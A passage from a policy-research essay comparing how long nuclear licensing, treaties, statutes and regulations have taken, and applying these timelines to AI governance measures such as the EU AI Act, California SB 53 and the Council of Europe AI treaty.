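The whole licensing process lengthened even more. Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, went from application to operating licence in four years, between 1956 and 1960. Seabrook in New Hampshire took 17, from 1973 to 1990. Seabrook had between six and seven times the capacity and cost more than 150 times as much, before adjusting for inflation. It was an extreme case, but two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania show the same trend at a single site. The first took six years from construction permit to operating licence, and the second, which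 received its permit in 1974, took 13.

The industry blamed regulators for delays, and one utility executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Some delays did come from new requirements. The emergency cooling rules led one plant to close and forced others into slow redesigns, partly because regulators had licensed reactors before the rules existed, and meeting a safety requirement costs far more after the concrete is poured.

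Workload was another cause. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. The applications were also harder to judge, because utilities wanted larger reactors closer to cities.

Opponents and courts added further delays. According to Longstreth and colleagues, opponents made major challenges at one hearing in 1966 and at nine in 1970. A law that took effect in 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC did as little as it thought the law allowed, mainly to avoid delaying licences. In July 1971 a federal court ruled against it in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and the extra reviews added about two years to every pending licence.

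After Three Mile Island, state governments could also delay a plant by refusing to help plan an evacuation. Massachusetts delayed the Seabrook plant, just across the state line, this way until the NRC decided in 1988 to accept plans written by the utility alone. New York's refusal helped keep the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island from entering commercial service.

Reactor orders also declined because demand for electricity grew more slowly in the 1970s than utilities had expected, while wages and financing costs rose. Utilities placed their last orders for new reactors in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the decline.

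Workload and complexity best explain the longer waits up to 1970, because the Calvert Cliffs ruling and Three Mile Island came later. For the later delays, it is harder to tell how much each cause contributed. The second Beaver Valley reactor took seven years longer than the first, but the NRC's pause in licensing lasted less than a year. Redesigns, weak demand and expensive finance probably account for much of the difference, though their effects cannot be separated by comparing only two reactors.

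In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created a single licence for construction and operation, so that companies would not build a plant and then have to change it. The first reactors to use it, two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, still took about 15 years from application to commercial operation, which began in 2023 and 2024. Builders found they needed 180 small design changes, and each had to go through the NRC's amendment process, so approving everything at the start saves time only if the design is finished.

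### The current push for speed

Congress has been trying to speed up licensing since at least 2019, when it told the NRC to create a new route for advanced reactors. The NRC issued the final rule on 30 March 2026, about seven years later. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act cut the fees for advanced reactor applicants and ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not "unnecessarily" limit nuclear power.

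President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It requires a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and limits the fees the NRC can collect if it runs late. Longstreth and colleagues warn that understaffed agencies often meet such deadlines by delaying the start of the clock. The order is meant to prevent this by starting the clock at "the first required step in the regulatory process".

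The NRC also had to rewrite its own regulations, proposing new rules within nine months and finishing them within 18, by 23 November 2026. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* shows that by March 2026 the agency had completed three rules, one of them about freedom-of-information requests, and that every rule still at the proposal stage had a publication date after the nine-month deadline. Officials said that month that they were on target for November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year", according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026).

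The largest proposal, a 553-page revision of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), came out in July, more than two months later than the NRC was planning as of March. The first major reactor rule under Trump's order was ready on 22 October, 17 months after he signed the order. The rule lets companies reuse test data from government demonstration reactors (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*).

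Two more changes followed within weeks. Contested hearings, which often took years, should now finish in about a year, or in six months for the simplest cases, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the NRC announced it was narrowing the work of the advisory committee that had questioned Fermi 1 to focus on new designs and serious safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). Longstreth and colleagues support that change because the committee had been spending time on familiar reactors, but they worry that too much reform at once could slow the NRC and weaken public trust in it.

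Some reviews are already faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's construction permit application for an advanced reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. The review began before Trump signed his order and ended before the NRC had completed any major reactor rule under it, so the new rules cannot be the cause of the improvement.

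## How long treaties, statutes and regulations usually take

The treaties on nuclear weapons, ozone and biological weapons are famous and may not be typical, but researchers have also timed hundreds of more ordinary agreements. Governments usually took two to four years to negotiate a text, and often years more to ratify it. Almost all of these figures come from agreements that governments eventually concluded, so they mostly leave out negotiations that failed.

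### Negotiating a treaty

As late as 2006, scholars knew very little about what happens while governments bargain, because nobody had collected data on a large number of negotiations. To address this, Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, compiled a dataset of 170 agreements on a range of subjects, recording how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many countries took part.

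*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) measures the time from first written proposal to signature for 168 agreements. Using her data, the AI policy researcher Oliver Guest gives a mean of 2.9 years for agreements since 1945, and 3.2 years for security agreements that a great power had proposed. Measured the same way, the Biological Weapons Convention took three years and eight months, only a little longer than usual. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took nine years and eight months from Ireland's first proposal, about three times the average.

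When an intergovernmental organisation such as a UN agency made the first proposal, talks on security agreements took longer, but talks on other subjects took less time. Governments may prefer to run security talks themselves. If so, a UN proposal on AI could speed up talks or slow them down, depending on whether governments saw AI mainly as a security matter.

Economists have better data on trade agreements. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), Moser and Rose searched newspapers and newswires for the dates of 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009. They counted from the announcement that talks would begin to the day the countries reached a deal, which was often weeks or months before they signed it. The average was 28 months, but India and Sri Lanka signed an agreement in 1998 after only 26 days, while South Korea and Australia took almost 14 years to sign theirs.

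To find out what slowed the talks, Moser and Rose estimated a hazard rate, which is the rate at which talks that are still running reach a deal:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate that can change as the talks go on. Each x is a feature of the talks, such as the number of countries, and each β is how strongly that feature raises or lowers the rate. For talks between countries in different regions, β was −0.687. Since exp(−0.687) is about 0.5, such talks were half as likely to finish at any given moment as similar talks within one region. Doubling the number of countries cut the rate by about 36%. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner, but United States or European Union participation made no clear difference.

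The world trade rounds show a similar pattern. In 1947, 23 countries finished the first round in six months, but the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994 involved 123 and took seven and a half years. The next, the Doha Round, had run for over ten years without a result when Moser and Rose wrote their paper. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few rounds, and the later ones also covered more subjects. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders, 2016) found that trade agreements with deeper commitments took longer both to negotiate and to ratify.

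Trade deals are an imperfect guide to arms control, because a country that signs a bad arms treaty could lose a war rather than just money. Still, the results suggest that an AI agreement between two powers would avoid one common cause of delay, a large number of parties, even if it required a great deal of both.

Negotiators may also save time by making an agreement temporary. Bearce and colleagues (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Talks lasted twice as long for agreements with no expiry date as for those that had one or were otherwise short-term. The paper's favoured explanation is that a country has more reason to hold out for better terms if it will have to live with them for decades. But governments may also choose expiry dates for agreements that are already easier to reach,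 so adding one to a difficult treaty might not halve the negotiating time.

Campaigners have used figures like these to argue that treaties are quicker than people think. Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on access to knowledge and medicines, wanted a treaty on copyright exceptions for people with disabilities. The US government objected that treaties take a very long time. The group replied with a list of agreements, mostly on copyright and patents, whose texts had generally taken less than four years to negotiate, and often less than two. It acknowledged that the list included only successful negotiations.

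One of its examples shows how much the measured time depends on the starting date. The list gives one to two years for the Patent Law Treaty, which a committee negotiated between 1998 and June 2000. But the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, had proposed such a treaty in 1983, and experts worked on a more ambitious version from 1984 to 1990 before the effort stalled. Counting from 1983, the treaty took about 17 years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came after a failed attempt at a more ambitious agreement.

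### Guest's estimate for an AI treaty

In 2023 Guest, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to reach an agreement regulating training runs, the large computations that produce new AI models. The agreement would aim to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

Guest counts from what he calls a risk awareness moment, the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. The concern might follow a single accident or build up over years, and officials might reach that point before the public does, or one country before another. Reaching it takes more than salience, because ministers can give a danger sustained attention and still refuse to consider anything expensive.

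He began with past agreements in five reference classes, which are sets of cases used to estimate how long a new case will take:

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 years | 10% |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 years | 20% |
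| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to safeguards in force | 9.4 years | 20% |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 years | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 years | 30% |

The weighted average is:

(0.10 × 3.4) + (0.20 × 3.9) + (0.20 × 9.4) + (0.20 × 2.9) + (0.30 × 3.2) ≈ 4.5 years

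The safeguards agreements account for about two-fifths of that total, although they have only a fifth of the weight. Removing them and scaling the other weights up to 100% lowers the average to about 3.3 years.

There is a good case for excluding the safeguards agreements, because their 9.4 years include the wait for entry into force, while the other four figures stop at signature. But these agreements provide for inspections, and a treaty on AI training runs would probably need something similar. Guest included only richer countries because poorer ones were less able to build nuclear weapons and so had less at stake. For a reader who expects verification to be the hard part of an AI treaty, these agreements still deserve some weight, even though their figure covers a different interval.

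Simonelli's data gets half of the total weight, and the great-power security agreements appear in it twice, once on their own and once among all multilateral agreements. Guest notes that this kind of overlap makes past negotiations look more alike than they were.

He then lowered the figure from 4.5 years to about four, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between two and eight. He thought that starting the clock at a risk awareness moment instead of at formal talks would add only months. He made a larger downward adjustment because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than leaders usually do, though he noted that governments could stall while they learned which safety measures worked best.

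Nuclear history only partly supports this adjustment. Talks began soon after Hiroshima but failed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed soon after the Cuban missile crisis, but it followed years of negotiation. Fear seems to get talks started sooner more reliably than it produces a treaty.

The four years also apply only if serious talks take place and would eventually succeed. Guest put the chance of serious talks at about 40%, assuming that officials and the public in the United States and China had passed a risk awareness moment and that advocates pushed hard for an agreement. He thought it 60% likely that the United States and some of its allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China, and 70% likely that serious negotiations with China would then follow, which gives a combined chance of 42%.

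Guest makes clear that these are personal judgements. He had looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements come about, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

If four years is the midpoint of his range and every serious negotiation eventually succeeds, the chance of a signed treaty within four years of the risk awareness moment is 40% × 50%, or 20%. Within eight years, it is about 38%. "About four years" therefore sounds more hopeful than the full estimate, which implies that a treaty will probably never be signed.

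Guest estimated a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be fully in force or countries would mostly be following it informally.

### From signature to entry into force

Most treaties take longer than that, because each country has to approve the text under its own law, usually through its parliament.

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, studied 61 environmental treaties that European countries joined between 1972 and 1992. On average, a treaty took effect for a country 4.2 years after it was adopted. Country averages ranged from 3 to about 6.5 years. The average was 2.5 years for treaties on the atmosphere, 3.9 for those on nuclear and security issues, and 5.2 for those on rivers and seas. Korula also cites an earlier study of 33 international environmental agreements over seven decades, which found an average of 5.8 years.

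Countries where more people worried about climate change accepted treaties faster, but countries where more people worried about their local drinking water were much slower. Korula suggests that local concerns crowd out international ones because people have limited attention. This evidence is weak because the opinion data cover only 14 countries, but it fits the quick ratification of the atmospheric treaties, which received a lot of press coverage.

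Individual treaties vary widely around these averages. Most of the dates below come from Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, and the Paris Agreement dates come from WIPO's treaty database.

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Gap | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | November 1989 | September 1990 | 9½ months | 20 |
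| Outer Space Treaty | December 1966 | October 1967 | under 10 months | 5 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | December 2015 | November 2016 | under 11 months | 55, covering 55% of emissions |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | May 1992 | March 1994 | 1 year 10 months | 50 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months | 55, covering 55% of industrialised countries' emissions |
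| International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | December 1966 | January 1976 | 9 years | 35 |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | May 1969 | January 1980 | 10 years 8 months | 35 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | not in force | over 30 years so far | 44 named countries |

The number of ratifications required explains only part of the difference. The framework convention on climate change needed 50 and had them in less than two years, whereas the convention on the law of treaties needed 35 and took almost eleven. A treaty's obligations also matter. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on industrialised countries' emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which waited until late 2004 to ratify. The Paris Agreement had a similar threshold but let each country choose its own target,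 and it took effect much faster.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how requiring every important country to ratify can delay a treaty. It bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left legal. On the first day 71 countries signed it, and 187 have now done so, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body preparing to enforce it. But the treaty takes effect only 180 days after all 44 countries on a list have ratified it, so any one of them can block it.

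The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still needs nine ratifications to enter into force, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia's withdrawal increased the number of missing ratifications.

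Much of the treaty's monitoring network already works, although the treaty has not entered into force. By the end of 2025, engineers had installed and certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, which detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air. This could support Guest's view that countries may follow an agreement before it binds them. However, the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

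Haftel and Thompson (2013), in *Delayed ratification*, say their field had not taken the ratification stage seriously enough. They look for the causes of delay in domestic politics, including the limits on what a country's leaders can do alone. The US Senate's part in delaying the Biological Weapons Convention and blocking the test ban fits that approach.

### Statutes and regulations

National laws do not need other countries' consent, but it is harder to say how long they usually take. In the US Congress, every unfinished bill expires at the end of a two-year term, and its supporters have to introduce it again. This limits the time from introduction to enactment to two years, even if legislators have been proposing the same law for twenty, so an average based on successful bills would mostly measure the last attempt.

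The measured delay depends more on which event the count starts from. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act about five months after receiving a study of the damage a reactor accident could do, but it did not create a separate safety regulator until 17 years after Senator Anderson first raised the idea.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes most laws, and the member governments (in the Council) and the Parliament then negotiate the text. The EU's general data protection law was adopted four years and three months after it was proposed, and applied two years later. This is only one large law, and routine ones can be much quicker. In *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, Häge built a computer model in which simulated negotiators form coalitions. The model predicts that talks take longer when there are more negotiators and when they are more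 patient. Moser and Rose found that real trade talks also take longer with more negotiators.

A statute often leaves the details to an agency, which must draft a regulation, invite comments and be ready to defend the result in court. The best figures on this stage concern the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace safety rules. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new licensing route for advanced reactors also took about seven years.

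Experts and officials told the auditors that Congress and the White House had added procedural steps, that courts demanded strong evidence, and that OSHA's priorities kept changing. When the agency focused on one standard, work on others slowed. The auditors could not explain every delay, as one of their directors acknowledged at a Senate hearing in April 2012.

Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which deals with health and labour, described workers' deaths during a delay in regulating combustible dust. The US Chemical Safety Board had recommended a rule to prevent dust explosions. Two years later, while OSHA was still working on the rule, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more at another plant. Nearly six years after the board's recommendation, there was still no rule.

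OSHA is unusually slow. According to *GAO Chief*, a report on the hearing in the trade magazine EHS Today, it takes 50% longer to issue a rule than the Environmental Protection Agency and several times longer than some other agencies. OSHA's average of nearly eight years implies an average of a little over five for the EPA. The OSHA figure is therefore a poor estimate for regulation in general, but it shows how long a rule can take even when the agency has had the legal power to write it for decades.

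### What the averages leave out

A list of concluded treaties omits failed talks and dangers that never led to talks, so it is an incomplete record for measuring how long treaties take. It would leave out the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which met for years after 1946 without producing a treaty, and the negotiations on inspections for biological weapons, which collapsed in 2001.

Most of the figures above cover only completed agreements and rules, so they can miss some of the longest delays. Moser and Rose used only signed trade agreements. OSHA's average covers the standards it finished, and the Senate testimony mentions even longer delays for some unfinished ones. Korula left out the Law of the Sea Convention because it had not entered into force ten years after its adoption, so one of the slowest environmental treaties of the period does not affect her average. By June 1968, only 138 of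 the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General had entered into force, according to the Union of International Associations. Some of the other 41 were probably recent, but an average based on the 138 would leave out nearly a quarter of the treaties.

Survival analysis, a set of methods medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can correct for part of this. Suppose governments open eight sets of talks. Four produce a treaty, after 1, 2, 4 and 5 years. The other four are unfinished when a researcher looks at them, and have lasted 3, 6, 8 and 10 years so far.

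The talks that produced the four treaties took three years on average, but this excludes the half of the talks that are unfinished. Including those at their present lengths raises the average to 4.9 years, which is still too low because they have not ended.

Survival analysis uses each negotiation for as long as the researcher can observe it. At every date on which a treaty appears, the researcher asks what share of the talks still running at that point carried on without one. Multiplying these shares together gives S(t), the estimated share of talks that are still without a treaty after t years:

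S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of talks still under observation just before a treaty, and d is the number that end in a treaty at that point.

| Years since talks opened | Still under observation | New treaties | Share that carry on | Estimated share without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 45% |

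Seven sets of talks are under observation at year 2 but only five at year 4, because one produced a treaty at year 2 and another was only three years old. The three-year-old talks count for their first three years and then drop out, without counting as a success or a failure. The estimated share without a treaty first falls below half at five years, so the median wait is five years instead of three. After that, the data don't show when the remaining talks will finish, or whether they will.

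The calculation assumes that the talks that drop out would have gone on much like the others. If the three-year-old talks had collapsed for good, the share without a treaty after five years would be 50% instead of 45%. A researcher therefore has to know which talks are slow and which have collapsed, and diplomats may not admit that talks have collapsed, as happened after the Baruch Plan failed.

Researchers use survival models to study ratification, where records are good. *Regional patterns of multilateral treaty cooperation* applies them to 179 countries and 245 UN agreements from 1945 to 2018, so countries that never ratified remain in the data. Negotiations are harder to study because nobody keeps a full list of the ones that failed. Moser and Rose also used a survival model, but they could not correct for failed talks because their sample contained none.

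No statistical method can account for talks that never began unless someone first lists the dangers that might have led to them. Guest's separate 40% estimate roughly addresses the same gap. Histories of known disasters, such as asbestos, have the opposite bias and overstate the usual delay. The true figure for a newly recognised danger probably lies between the short averages for successful talks and the long delays in the best-known cases.

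### The four main cases by stage

The averages are fairly close to the length of the final negotiations in two of the four cases. The Biological Weapons Convention took two years and nine months to negotiate, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years, counting from the serious negotiations of 1965. The cases differ much more in how long governments waited before they were ready to negotiate a mutually acceptable text.

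The table's 22 years for nuclear weapons start with the opening of the Baruch talks, so they include the failed first attempt. For nuclear power, the end date is the 1954 act, which created the licensing system, because the 1946 act was mainly about weapons and secrecy. Hiroshima is an imperfect starting date for reactors, since people were worried about bombs at the time, but it allows a comparison with the treaty.

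| Stage | Nuclear weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | Biological weapons (1972 convention) | Nuclear power (US licensing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning to salience | 1 year 1 month | about a year | about 43 years | none (both dated to Hiroshima) |
| Salience to formal talks or a bill | 10 months | about 11½ years | 11 months | 9 years, including the next stage |
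| Talks or bill to adopted text | 22 years | 9½ months | 2 years 9 months | included above |
| Adopted text to entry into force | 1 year 8 months | 15½ months | 2 years 11½ months | counted as immediate |
| Entry into force to effective controls | about 4 years (export list) or 27 years (stricter inspection rules) | 6 months | 0 to 17 years or more | 2 to 3 years (radiation) or 17 to 26 years (cooling and evacuation) |
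| **Salience to adopted text** | 22 years 11 months | about 12 years | 3 years 8 months | 9 years |
| **Early warning to entry into force** | 25 years 8 months | about 14½ years | almost 50 years | 9 years |

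## How quickly governments have acted on AI so far

Once politicians began to pay attention, governments acted sooner on AI than they had on ozone or nuclear weapons. China's binding rules on chatbots took effect eight and a half months after the release of ChatGPT. California's law on catastrophic AI risk took effect just over two and a half years after politicians began to pay attention to that danger. But the laws on catastrophic risk mostly require developers to write safety plans and report accidents. None of them limits how powerful an AI system may become, and no treaty on AI has entered into force.

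### When to start the clock

Mathematicians warned about uncontrollable machines long before anyone could build one. Norbert Wiener did so in *Science* in 1960. In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about the danger, *Superintelligence* (2014).

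These arguments were about machines that did not exist. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs was also theoretical, but other chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory, whereas nobody could test Good's claim. For catastrophic risk, 2014 is a defensible date for the early warning, because by then the argument was detailed enough for critics to criticise in detail. Counting from Good's claim instead would make the delay 49 years longer.

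The best starting date for measuring how quickly governments have acted is November 2022 for the everyday harms of chatbots and May 2023 for catastrophic risk. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and legislators soon had questions about false information, privacy and jobs. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within ten days Britain had announced a summit on AI safety. That November, at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

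Attention to safety then faded, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the "whiplash" after the Bletchley summit. Within two years, Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and the 2025 summit had "action" in its title instead of "safety". Many attendees thought it was more like a trade show. Chesterman sees signs of a change in mid-2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model raised fears about cyberattacks.

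By late 2026 AI was getting a lot of attention in American politics. In an October poll by AP-NORC, most adults said it was developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), calls AI a newly prominent issue in the November elections and expects it to top the next Congress's agenda. But candidates talked mainly about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, says AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

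In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rejects compulsory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The order is weak evidence that the United States has passed Guest's risk awareness moment and would consider extreme measures.

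### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few, such as social scoring, and setting detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as choosing whom to hire. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act*, the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. They signed the law on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, three years and three months after the proposal.

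European legislators happened to be working on the AI Act already when ChatGPT appeared, so they could respond without starting a new bill. Even so, developers of general-purpose models had no duties under the Act until August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

The rest of the Act applies in stages, two of which legislators have since postponed:

| Date | What applies | Time since proposal |
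|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that the EU already regulates | 7 years 3 months |

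One of the main reasons for the postponement was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it is complying with the law, so in practice the standards set out what it has to do. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The United States had a similar gap after 1954 between its law on licensing reactors and the technical rules.

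The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. The European Parliament briefing dates its adoption to 29 May 2026, while Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, puts the Parliament's vote in June. On either date, delaying the rules took about half a year, compared with more than three years to write them. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the amendment changed little and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She has a point about the time, since the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines and have just over a year to finish before the first new one.

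### China and South Korea

China moved fastest. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies on 10 July. The measures took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft was published.

The agencies could move that quickly because they were writing regulations under existing data and cybersecurity laws, so they did not need a legislative vote. They also softened the draft, which would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final text calls only for effective steps to improve it. The final measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. Providers must keep illegal content out of their answers, uphold "core socialist values", protect personal data and avoid discrimination. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment.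 None of these rules is aimed at catastrophic risk. A Chinese standards committee has since published a framework with a separate tier for the most advanced systems, as GCSP notes, but it is guidance, not law.

South Korea took more than four years to pass a basic law on AI, though the assembly that passed it took less than seven months. Members of the National Assembly introduced the first such bills in 2020, and those bills expired with the assembly's term in May 2024. A new assembly opened on 30 May, merged 19 new bills and passed the result on 26 December. The law entered into force on 22 January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

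Most of the Korean law concerns promoting the industry, labelling AI-generated content and supervising AI in areas such as health care. It also requires developers of very powerful systems to assess and reduce risks. The implementing decree identifies these systems partly by the computing used to train them, with a reference point of about 10²⁶ operations.

### California and New York

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California legislature's first bill on catastrophic AI risk, on 7 February 2024, soon after Bletchley. It would have required developers of the largest models to build in a shutdown mechanism, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. The legislature passed it in late August despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled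 out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise the alarm. The new bill dropped the vetoed bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and outside audits, and it became law partly because it required less, as Britain's asbestos rules had in 1931.

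New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June of the same session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

### A treaty without enough ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the only binding treaty devoted to AI. It set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible, and a second committee began drafting the text in 2022. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September.

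The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI is developed and used in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not apply to national defence or, in most cases, to research, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. These exclusions cover much of what worries people about very powerful AI. They probably also made the the treaty easier to sign. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan have all signed it.

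Few signatories have ratified the treaty. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including 15 of the 46 member countries, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The EU also declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so joining should change little for businesses in Europe.

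A wait of just over two years is not unusual, and shorter than the average for the environmental treaties Korula studied. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU's ratification a significant milestone, but the treaty still does not bind anyone.

### Which measures address catastrophic risk

| Measure | Proposed | Final text | In force | Proposal to force | Catastrophic risk? |
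|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024, in stages to 2028 | 3 years 3 months | Partly: the most capable general-purpose models |
| Chinese generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | No |
| South Korean basic law | After May 2024 (earlier bills from 2020) | December 2024 | January 2026 | under 20 months | Partly: the most powerful systems |
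| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | never | none | Yes |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | just under a year | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | Due January 2027 | about 22 months | Yes |
| Council of Europe treaty | 2022 | May 2024 | Not in force | over 4 years so far | Not specifically |

The GCSP commentary argues that the major powers are converging on a short list of extreme dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. It notes that several governments apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than around 10²⁶ operations, and that many want developers to test models before release. The governments do seem to be worried about similar dangers, but the commentary counts voluntary frameworks and draft bills alongside laws. Only a few of the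 measures it mentions legally require developers to address these dangers, and neither the United States nor China has passed a national law that does.

For catastrophic risk, the EU and California have gone furthest through the five stages:

| Stage | California SB 53 | EU duties for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning to salience | 2014 to May 2023, about 9 years | about 9 years |
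| Salience to a bill | 8 months, to SB 1047 | none, since a bill was already open |
| Bill to adopted text | just under 20 months, including the veto | 12½ months, counted from salience |
| Text to entry into force | 3 months | 7 weeks |
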